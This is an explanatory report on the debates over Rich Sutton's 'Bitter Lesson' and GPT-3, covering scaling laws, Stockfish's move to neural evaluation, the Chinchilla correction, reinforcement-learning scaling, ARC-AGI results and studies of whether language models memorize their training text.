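# The r/MachineLearning debates on scaling: Sutton's Bitter Lesson and GPT-3

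## What is r/MachineLearning, and what does the Bitter Lesson claim?

r/MachineLearning is a discussion forum on the website Reddit for people who study or build machine-learning systems, programs that get better at a task by adjusting themselves to data. In 2019 and 2020 its users, along with researchers writing on blogs and on Twitter, argued about how far artificial intelligence could get simply by using more computing power. Much of the argument turned on "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay that the computer scientist Rich Sutton published in March 2019. It grew sharper in 2020, when the company OpenAI published a paper on how language models improve with size and then GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors.

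The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, a directory entry, lists roughly 3.1 million members. Its yearly growth figures add up to about 850,000 members at the end of 2019 and 1.5 million a year later, so the forum nearly doubled in 2020, the year of GPT-3. The forum's description directs beginners, career questions and dataset requests elsewhere, and discussion of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with a person's all-round competence) to r/singularity. The beginners' forum r/learnmachinelearning directs its readers to r/MachineLearning for research, according to The Hive Index's *r/learnmachinelearning*. If the same rules applied in 2020, r/MachineLearning was the obvious place to discuss a paper on scaling, but not where scaling might lead. That year a separate forum, r/mlscaling, began covering work on models with billions of parameters. *ML Scaling Subreddit*, a page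 on the essayist Gwern Branwen's site, compares such work to high-energy physics, with its large investments and consortia.

Reddit's pages were not available, so this report describes the threads only from what named authors published about them and does not quote users' comments.

### Some terms

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters. During pretraining, a program runs the network over a large body of text, compares its probabilities with the piece that actually comes next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that piece more probable. Any training for particular tasks comes afterwards.

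The loss is the average error of these predictions, and lower is better. For a text of N pieces the usual measure is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(piece i | all earlier pieces)

A model's loss is 0.69 if it always gives the correct piece a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it always gives it one tenth. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text.

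Few-shot prompting happens after training. A user types a few worked examples into the model's input, such as three English words each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters.

### The argument of the essay

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to get more of it. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) begins with the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This is a generalised form of Moore's law, the trend by which chips hold ever more transistors. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton assumes that computation per dollar doubles every 18 months, which means it grows about a hundredfold in ten years.

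Most researchers nevertheless work as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge of the task would be one of the few ways to improve results, and for a single project that is a sensible choice. But much more computation becomes available soon afterward, and methods that can use it then perform better. Sutton grants that using human knowledge need not conflict with using more computation, but in practice it does, because time spent on one is unavailable for the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

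Sutton supports his argument with four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s between systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract and statistical models that did far more calculation. The statistical models won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and more on computation. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed detectors for edges and other features for neural networks that keep only convolution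 (applying the same small filter at every place in the image) and a few related assumptions.

Sutton sees a common sequence in these cases. Researchers build in their knowledge, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to him to scale without limit. He therefore advises designers to stop trying to write down simple accounts of space, objects and other agents, which are endlessly complicated, and to build in only "meta-methods" that can find such structure themselves.

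This evidence is suggestive but fairly loose. Sutton picked the four fields and did not tally the cases in which built-in knowledge lasted. He also set no date by which the general method should win, so the claim is hard to refute at any particular moment.

### Three claims about scale

People who cited the essay often ran together three claims that are worth holding apart. One is that more compute helps: take a given method, give it more computation, and its performance rises. Another is that general methods eventually beat built-in knowledge. This compares two methods, and says that there is some amount of computation C* beyond which the general one stays ahead:

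P_general(C) > P_knowledge(C) for all C > C*

The strong scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging a suitable simple network, along with its data and compute, is enough to produce general intelligence.

The claims are largely independent of each other. A knowledge-heavy program may also improve with more compute and never lose its lead, in which case more compute helps but there is no C*. Or the general method may overtake its rival and then level off well short of general intelligence, in which case the comparative claim is true but the sufficiency claim is false.

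Sutton's essay argues that methods that rely on computation have historically beaten those that rely on human knowledge. It takes for granted that computation helps, but never says that enlarging a known design is enough. In the speech case, computation helped when "a means was found to put it to good use", and someone had to invent the means. Sutton is more explicit in the Sequoia Capital interview, where he says the field does need "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. His text supports the "soft" reading that Anna Rogers (2026) describes in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, which is limited to the historical comparison, rather than the "hard" reading, on which scale is all you need.

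### Human design and the price of computation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He mainly argued that machine learning still depended on human knowledge, which was now applied in different places. Convolutional networks recognise a cat in any corner of a photograph because people designed them to treat all positions alike; a network that had to learn this from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also label the data and, for most new problems, choose the architecture and the training regime. Brooks gave the example of a network for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, since they know that stop signs are red. Brooks argued that collecting enough labelled images to teach a network about colour would build in human knowledge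 just as much as programming it directly.

Sutton partly anticipates this objection, since his essay lists convolution among the ideas that survive. His view can only be defended as a matter of degree, because assuming that objects can appear anywhere is much weaker than supplying a catalogue of edges and shapes, and it leaves far more to be learned. That defence seems right for vision, though it means accepting that human design still plays some part. The point about labels is harder to answer, and Sutton later made a very similar argument against language models.

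Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He wrote that some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and only very large companies could pay to train the biggest networks. If prices stopped falling, Sutton's argument would be weaker, because it depends on the decline. Training compute could still grow for a while, since a company can get ten times the computation at constant prices by spending ten times as much. But that would support Brooks's complaint that only very large companies can afford the research. Brooks's own lesson was that one should count the total cost of a solution, including human ingenuity and energy.

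Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, objected to Sutton's framing of the choice on Twitter that same month, arguing that researchers always build in some knowledge, so the question is which knowledge and when. On this view, the discarded edge detectors are by-products of a search for good assumptions and do not show that the search was a mistake. A reader commenting on Brooks's post proposed a useful criterion, which is to build in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones. Convolution does well by that standard, while a rule that a bishop is worth three pawns does badly because it is false in many positions.

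### Stockfish: rules, then a mixture, then a network

Computer chess soon provided another example. Stockfish, a free chess program maintained by volunteers, searches a tree of possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020 it calculated these scores with a formula of chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned over many test games. On 6 August 2020 the developers added a second evaluator, a small neural network called NNUE. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that programmers first developed the design for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and that the network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth.

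In two tests, of 60,000 and 40,000 games, the network beat the handwritten formula by 93 and 89 Elo points. Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess, and a 90-point lead means scoring about 63%, with a draw counted as half a win. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, used the network by default. By the project's own figures, it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11.

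The handwritten formula stayed in the program for three more years because it was faster. On the day the network arrived, a code change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) restricted it to positions where the two sides had fairly equal material and left lopsided positions to the formula. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to project documentation reproduced in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess. With that gap, the weaker side loses four points in every five. Version 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without the formula, and Stockfish reported a gain of up to 27 Elo points over version 16, though other changes contributed. The same release added a second, smaller network to judge easily decided positions quickly.

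This closely follows Sutton's sequence, including the period when a mixture worked best. It also supports Whiteson's "when", because the rules were still worth keeping in 2020 but not by 2023. Brooks could point out that people still designed the search procedure and the network, which is built so that a typical move requires recalculating only part of it. This lets it run on ordinary processors. By version 16.1, the network was on its eighth architecture. Some of the knowledge in the old rules probably also passed into the early networks through the evaluations they learned from.

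### Do large language models follow the lesson?

Many people who build language models regard the models as the essay's best confirmation. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that the essay has become something like scripture among these researchers. He says they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation. Sutton is much less sure that language models pass this test.

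Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, proposed an alternative in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge systems can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Megan Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025). They want agents that learn over one long stream of activity instead of in short conversations, act on their surroundings through more than dialogue, and receive rewards based on the results of their actions instead of on people's advance judgement of those actions.

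In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether language models follow the Bitter Lesson. Sutton answered that they clearly use massive computation, as far as the internet's supply of text allows, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. His underlying objection is that a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen in the world as a result of its own actions. He also objects that it has no goal against which an answer could count as right or wrong, and that its parameters don't change when something unexpected happens.

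Patel asked why one could not start with a language model and then train it by experience, and pointed out that reinforcement learning on top of such models had produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He said that starting from human knowledge does not have to do harm, but in practice it always has, because people get locked into it. This argument rests on the track record, and in the same conversation Sutton called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. The mathematics results count against a strong version of the lesson, because human text was a workable starting point for them.

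Karpathy accepts part of the criticism. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he agrees that today's leading models involve human choices at every stage and that nobody has a single clean algorithm that can be left to learn from the world. But he doubts Sutton's two favourite examples of how it should be done. AlphaZero surpassed its predecessor, AlphaGo, without using any human games, but Go is a closed game with fixed rules. Sutton's other example is animals, which he says learn by trial and error and never from examples of correct behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises Karpathy's reply, which is that animals depend on an outer loop of evolution, while language models are "ghosts" produced by a quite different process. Pretraining would then do for a model roughly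 what evolution does for a newborn animal. This is a good objection to the idea that learning starts from nothing. It is a weaker objection to the Bitter Lesson itself, because evolution is also trial and error on an enormous scale, and no person supplied its knowledge.

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed, and had told Sequoia Capital that language models were both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They were a positive example while they had a whole internet to absorb, but become a negative one once that finite supply of data begins to hold them back. Sutton doesn't think synthetic data, which is training material that programs generate, solves this problem. Javed's reason is that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving companies train largely in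 simulators and do well. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and correct the simulators. Brooks had made much the same argument about labelled images in 2019 and concluded that human ingenuity is unavoidable, whereas Sutton and Javed conclude that the agent should build its own simulator from experience.

They do not reject pretraining. Javed said that developers can do as much of it as they like, and that the disagreement is over what comes next, when the parameters freeze. Continuing to update them on one example at a time destroys what the network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own learned step size, so that most barely move when a new example arrives, and continually adding units with random starting values, which ordinary training then keeps or discards depending on how useful they are.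 Javed does not expect this to work as an addition to existing models, because the step sizes have to be learned from the beginning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's company goes further and uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data.

Neither approach has yet produced results comparable to those of large language models. In a lecture that The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in May, Sutton said that the field still lacks reliable continual learning, and gave this as the main reason for having no large-scale examples.

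## Did GPT-3 show that scale alone yields general capability?

Sutton's examples compare rival methods, but evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis has to show what happens to a single design as it gets larger. OpenAI published detailed results of this kind for language models in January 2020 and extended them with GPT-3 four months later.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Transformers are networks that, at each point in a text, can draw directly on everything before it. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings (the tables that turn words and positions into numbers). The team trained the models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three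 points.

The loss L followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, for N parameters

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, for D tokens of text

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, for training compute C in petaflop/s-days

A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The network's shape made little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

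This looks like good evidence that size matters more than design, but only within the Transformer family. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network, which predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on the later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that, with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this seems to contradict the exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The advice favors size because larger models learn more from each token. In the researchers' fits, the part of the loss due to short training shrinks quickly as training goes on, while the part due to small size shrinks very slowly as the model grows, so most of the extra compute should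 go into size. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) acknowledged several limits of its laws. A pure power law predicts that loss falls towards zero, but text is partly unpredictable, so the real curve must flatten somewhere. The paper's equations contradict each other at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. The paper had no theory of why the laws held, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats such laws as local empirical models. The 2020 paper also did not test whether a lower loss makes a model better at useful tasks.

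### What GPT-3 could do

That last gap is the one GPT-3 addressed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3 itself, each on 300 billion tokens. The design was almost the same as that of GPT-2, its predecessor of 1.5 billion parameters. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight deviation. The fitted curve is

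L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C again in petaflop/s-days. Multiplying the compute by ten gives

L(10C) / L(C) = 10^−0.048 ≈ 0.90

so the loss falls by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which puts its loss at 1.73, and ten times as much would bring it to 1.55. This is like raising the probability of the correct token from 18% to 21%. Whether that is worth ten times the money depends on what the model can do with it.

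Brown and colleagues therefore ran GPT-3 on dozens of tasks without training it further on examples of each task (fine-tuning). They gave it an instruction, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token input, usually 10 to 100. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

| Task | No examples | One | Several | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
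| TriviaQA: trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions: factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Remove symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| RACE-h: school reading exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| SuperGLUE: average of eight language tasks | – | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC: is a word used in the same sense twice? | – | – | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 beat the best specialised systems on a few tasks and lost badly on others. It was weak at comparing two sentences, and did no better than chance on WiC, a SuperGLUE task, with any wording the team tried. It was more convincing as a writer of short news articles. About 80 people correctly told its articles from human ones 52% of the time, compared with 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model.

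The evidence for generality is the breadth of these results more than any single score. GPT-3 produced them all with one fixed set of parameters, whereas most of the rival systems had trained on thousands of examples of the task they were tested on. GPT-3 is a real step towards general capability but falls short of it, since it answered fewer than half the questions correctly on a school reading exam.

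### A bigger GPT-2 or a qualitative jump?

The blogger nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, was unimpressed by GPT-3. In "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", published in late May 2020 and also discussed on r/MachineLearning, nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, and that everyone already knew from GPT-2 that enlarging a Transformer does surprising things.

nostalgebraist also doubted that the model learned much from its examples. On SuperGLUE, one example helped, but after that the curve was nearly flat. This is a fair reading of that graph, and RACE-h looks much the same. It does not hold across the paper, since the scores for WebQuestions and for removing symbols rose steeply. Even there, the examples may only have told the model which task it was facing, as nostalgebraist suspected.

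The third complaint was that standard benchmarks were the wrong target. GPT-2 had been exciting because it showed a broad grasp of language, and nostalgebraist saw little point in showing that a far larger model could match older systems on narrow tests. In the most interesting experiment, GPT-3 was given the definition of a made-up word and then used it in a sentence, but this was tried only a handful of times and not properly measured.

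Gwern Branwen agreed about the benchmarks but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern called GPT-3 a qualitative leap that largely did not show up on the usual tests, and pointed to its poems, jokes and mostly working computer code. Gwern had expected the scaling curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, but they had not. The essay took this as support for the strong scaling hypothesis, and argued that sophisticated behaviour emerges in larger networks because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Gwern contrasted this with a weak version, attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and can then scale each one.

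Gwern's argument also explains how a 10% fall in loss could matter. A model first learns spelling and common phrases, which lower the loss a lot. What it still has to learn is rarer and more difficult. Writing "he" for a woman named earlier in the sentence barely raises the average error, but any reader would notice it. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer, lowers the average error even less. On this view, the last small reductions in loss require something like reasoning.

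This is plausible, but it gives no way of telling which ability appears at which loss, as Gwern admitted. Gwern also overstated how far the loss had fallen. He wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 was calculated with base-2 logarithms and the 1.73 with natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the drop was about a quarter.

### Cost and reception

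Many people objected to the price. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda, Li estimated that one training run would cost $4.6 million. Li divided the run's 3.14 × 10²³ operations by the theoretical speed of one Nvidia V100 chip, which gave 355 years, and priced that time at $1.50 an hour. This rough estimate uses list prices, not OpenAI's actual bill, and leaves out staff and earlier experiments. The post drew more than 200 comments on Reddit. Gwern replied, correctly, that such sums are trivial by the standards of big science, but this does not resolve Brooks's worry that only very large companies could afford the research.

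Gwern also described the early reception as "snidely dismissive" where there was any at all, and referred readers who wanted more to r/mlscaling. Some experts were unimpressed, but the record does not show that they generally dismissed the work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has published its four referees' reports on the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). One referee called the paper seminal and recommended it for the best-paper award. Another found little scientific insight in it and thought the gains unsurprising given so much more data and computation, but still considered it worth accepting. A third warned that hardly anyone outside a few industry laboratories could reproduce it. The conference selected the paper for an oral presentation and gave it an Outstanding Paper award.

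*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, provides similar evidence. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its data, and several expected the trend to continue. The participants were not a random sample of experts, and people can admire a paper without accepting the strong scaling hypothesis. Still, Gwern's description fits the first weeks better than the year as a whole.

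nostalgebraist later reviewed the 2020 post and withdrew parts of it. It had been "just wrong" to call this about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable, because it is valuable to know what happens across such a large jump in scale, even if the answer is nothing new. nostalgebraist had also been too confident that large Transformers are fundamentally like small ones, though still believed it. The biggest misjudgement concerned prompting. nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was taken by surprise when OpenAI began selling access to the model on that basis.

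nostalgebraist's main criticisms remained that it was confusing to call few-shot prompting a form of learning, and that the paper mostly reproduced the results of older models instead of finding out what GPT-3 could newly do. The second point is a good one, and it is compatible with Gwern's enthusiasm because a disappointing paper can describe an important model.

### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that OpenAI had not used its compute well, although both sides of the debate had assumed it had. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should increase about 3.2-fold, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing parameters about 5-fold and tokens about 2-fold.

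Kaplan and colleagues' main error was in how they judged short training runs. Training adjusts the parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones later, and the final small steps lower the loss noticeably. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through, before the small steps, was higher than it would have been on a schedule planned for that length. This made training on less data seem less effective than it was and led them to favour larger models. Many of their models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the two teams counted parameters differently, since Kaplan's left out the embeddings and Hoffmann's included them.

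GPT-3 shows how much this mattered. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

That is about 1.7 tokens per parameter. The results of Hoffmann and colleagues imply about 20. Setting D = 20N and keeping the compute the same gives

120 × N² = 3.15 × 10²³, so N ≈ 51 billion and D ≈ 1 trillion

OpenAI could therefore have trained a model less than a third the size of GPT-3 on more than three times as much text, and probably got a better one for the same money.

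Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. GPT-3, trained with a little over half as much compute, had scored 43.9%.

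Chinchilla is evidence against the idea that the number of parameters is what matters, but not against scaling, because much of the improvement came from training on more data. It also means that GPT-3's failures in 2020 did not show the limit of what its compute could achieve. But Chinchilla improved on Gopher with the same amount of compute, because people had worked out how to use it better.

### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

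GPT-3 learned only by predicting text. Developers of later models added reinforcement learning, with whole answers as the actions and scores from a program or another model as the rewards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes this as central to training by then and reports a study of more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip). Performance followed an S-shaped curve instead of a power law. A curve of this type has the form

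P(C) = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

where P₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and b sets the steepness. Some levelling off is inevitable, since no model can get more than 100% of answers right. The informative result is that the ceiling was substantially higher for larger models. Larger pretrained models therefore make reinforcement learning more productive, and more reinforcement learning on a small model does not fully make up for its size.

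Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting a model write a long chain of reasoning or try several approaches before it answers. The 2020 scaling laws leave this out because C covers only training computation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost of each task partly for this reason.

ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. They are a fair test of the scaling hypothesis because Gwern suggested in 2020 that something like Chollet's puzzles might capture the abilities that ordinary benchmarks missed. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small interactive environments without explaining the rules or the goal.

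OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize used its standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test. This harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only with a special setup.

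The choice of setup made a difference of about 37 points for GPT-6 Astra, with the model's size unchanged. A defender of scaling can reply that a harness only helps the model use abilities it already has and doesn't supply answers. That is probably right, since GPT-3 would hardly have scored 99.9% with the same software. But the standard score is also very high for this kind of test, and it doesn't show how much of the model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

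Faisal also reports that smaller competitors raised the best score in the contest on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The winning programs run offline, and Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation during the test. If that is right, methods mattered a great deal in this contest too.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure scaling, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He claimed vindication because Astra writes compact symbolic descriptions of each environment as it plays (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He also doubted that success on ARC-AGI proves general intelligence and expected plenty of failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. The symbolic notes suggest that such models are useful, but not that people have to build them in by hand. A system that learned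 to write its own would be consistent with Sutton's essay. Outsiders know too little about how OpenAI built Astra to tell whether it supports Marcus or Sutton.

How much of this counts against the strong scaling hypothesis depends on what "alone" means. If it means making a text predictor larger and changing nothing else, the leading systems of 2026 are not examples of it. Gwern described a looser version in the 2020 essay, imagining a much larger Transformer, trained on video and robotics as well as text, as the backbone of an agent that plans and learns by reinforcement across thousands of tasks. According to a note added in October 2025, this is roughly what happened. To test the strict version more directly, developers would have to spend a 2026 system's compute entirely on text prediction and compare the result with a model trained by the usual mixture of methods.

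## Had GPT-3 only memorized its training text?

GPT-3's scores are evidence of general capability only if the model worked the answers out. Critics often said that such models had merely memorized the internet, which can mean three things. The model might copy stretches of training text word for word. It might have seen the test questions and their answers during training, which is called contamination. Or it might match familiar patterns, getting common cases right without having learned a rule that also works on rare ones.

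Copying, contamination and pattern matching each require different evidence. To detect copying, researchers give a model the start of a training passage and compare its continuation with the original. Ideally, they also run the same test on a model that never saw the passage. To detect contamination, they search the training data for the test questions and compare scores with and without the questions they find. Pattern matching is harder to detect. The best test is to vary something that shouldn't affect a model that has learned the rule, such as how often the numbers in a sum appear in ordinary text.

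### Copying passages

Language models do copy some of the time. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated many texts with GPT-2 and picked out those to which the model gave a suspiciously high probability, for instance compared with a smaller model. They checked 1,800 of these with OpenAI's help, and 604 turned out to be training text. Most were things such as news headlines, licences and log files, but some contained people's contact details, and the team could extend one piece of code to 1,450 lines. They also found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had released.

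The search was designed to find copies, so the one-third share among its candidates doesn't apply to GPT-2's output as a whole. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring an overall rate. It tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the open research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The paper counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the text before it, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. By this measure, GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

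In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the memorized share by 19 percentage points. Passages that occurred only a few times rarely came out. As a control, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had. So most of the matches were copied from the training data, but a few were passages that any good model could continue, such as number sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) makes the same point with a different test. Researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from a model's training data and trained it again, and the new model still completed a significant fraction of them.

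### Did GPT-3 see its data only once?

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, believed that bigger models just memorized more until he read the GPT-3 paper. He pointed out that GPT-3's training did not complete even one pass through its data, yet the model had learned about topics that could have appeared at most once during training. He concluded that it could learn a whole concept from a single parameter update, which deep learning was supposed to be unable to do.

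The figures that Brown and colleagues give for the training data only partly support this.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

Leahy was right about most of the text, but about a third of training used sources that appeared roughly two or three times. Wikipedia, a likely source of much of GPT-3's general knowledge, was repeated the most.

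A bigger problem is that the number of passes over the training data measures how often the model saw each document, not each fact. The team removed near-duplicate documents, but a well-known fact still appears in thousands of different ones. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends strongly on how many training documents mention what the question is about, even for a model with 176 billion parameters. This is evidence against the idea that models reliably learn a fact from one exposure.

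Some people have claimed that models can copy a passage they have seen only once, but the 2020 extraction results are weak evidence for this. Although some of the extracted strings came from a single document, the listed random strings of this kind each occurred at least ten times within their document. GPT-2 went through its data about 12 times, so it saw each of these strings about 120 times or more.

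Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested the claim directly. They took partly trained models, inserted a new passage once into the training data and continued training. A model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced at most about 12 tokens of the passage, or about 5 if the researchers had shuffled its words. They also found that many passages a model seemed to have memorized from very few occurrences were templates, lists or slight variants of common text. The model could already produce some of these passages before they came up in training.

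This supports Leahy against the charge that GPT-3 copied its training text, because a model that sees most of its text once probably can't store much of it word for word. But GPT-3 is about 25 times larger than the largest model in that experiment, and larger models retain more. The experiment also doesn't support the claim that GPT-3 learned concepts in a single step.

### How much text could GPT-3 hold?

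One could also ask whether the training text would fit into the parameters at all. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization by compression. A model has memorized a passage to the extent that it allows the passage to be stored in fewer bits than general knowledge of the language would allow:

memorization = bits needed with a reference model − bits needed with both models

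They trained small models on random strings, where there is nothing general to learn and any improvement must be storage. As the team added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For GPT-3 that would be

175 × 10⁹ × 3.6 / 8 ≈ 79 × 10⁹ bytes, or 79 gigabytes

The filtered Common Crawl text alone took up 570 gigabytes, about seven times as much. That seems to rule out wholesale copying, but it is not a fair comparison, because text compresses well. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 corresponds to 2.5 bits per token (1.73 / ln 2). If one used its own predictions to compress the 300 billion tokens it trained on, they would shrink to

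300 × 10⁹ × 2.5 / 8 ≈ 94 × 10⁹ bytes

This is not much more than 79 gigabytes, although GPT-3 also needs some of its parameters to make those predictions in the first place.

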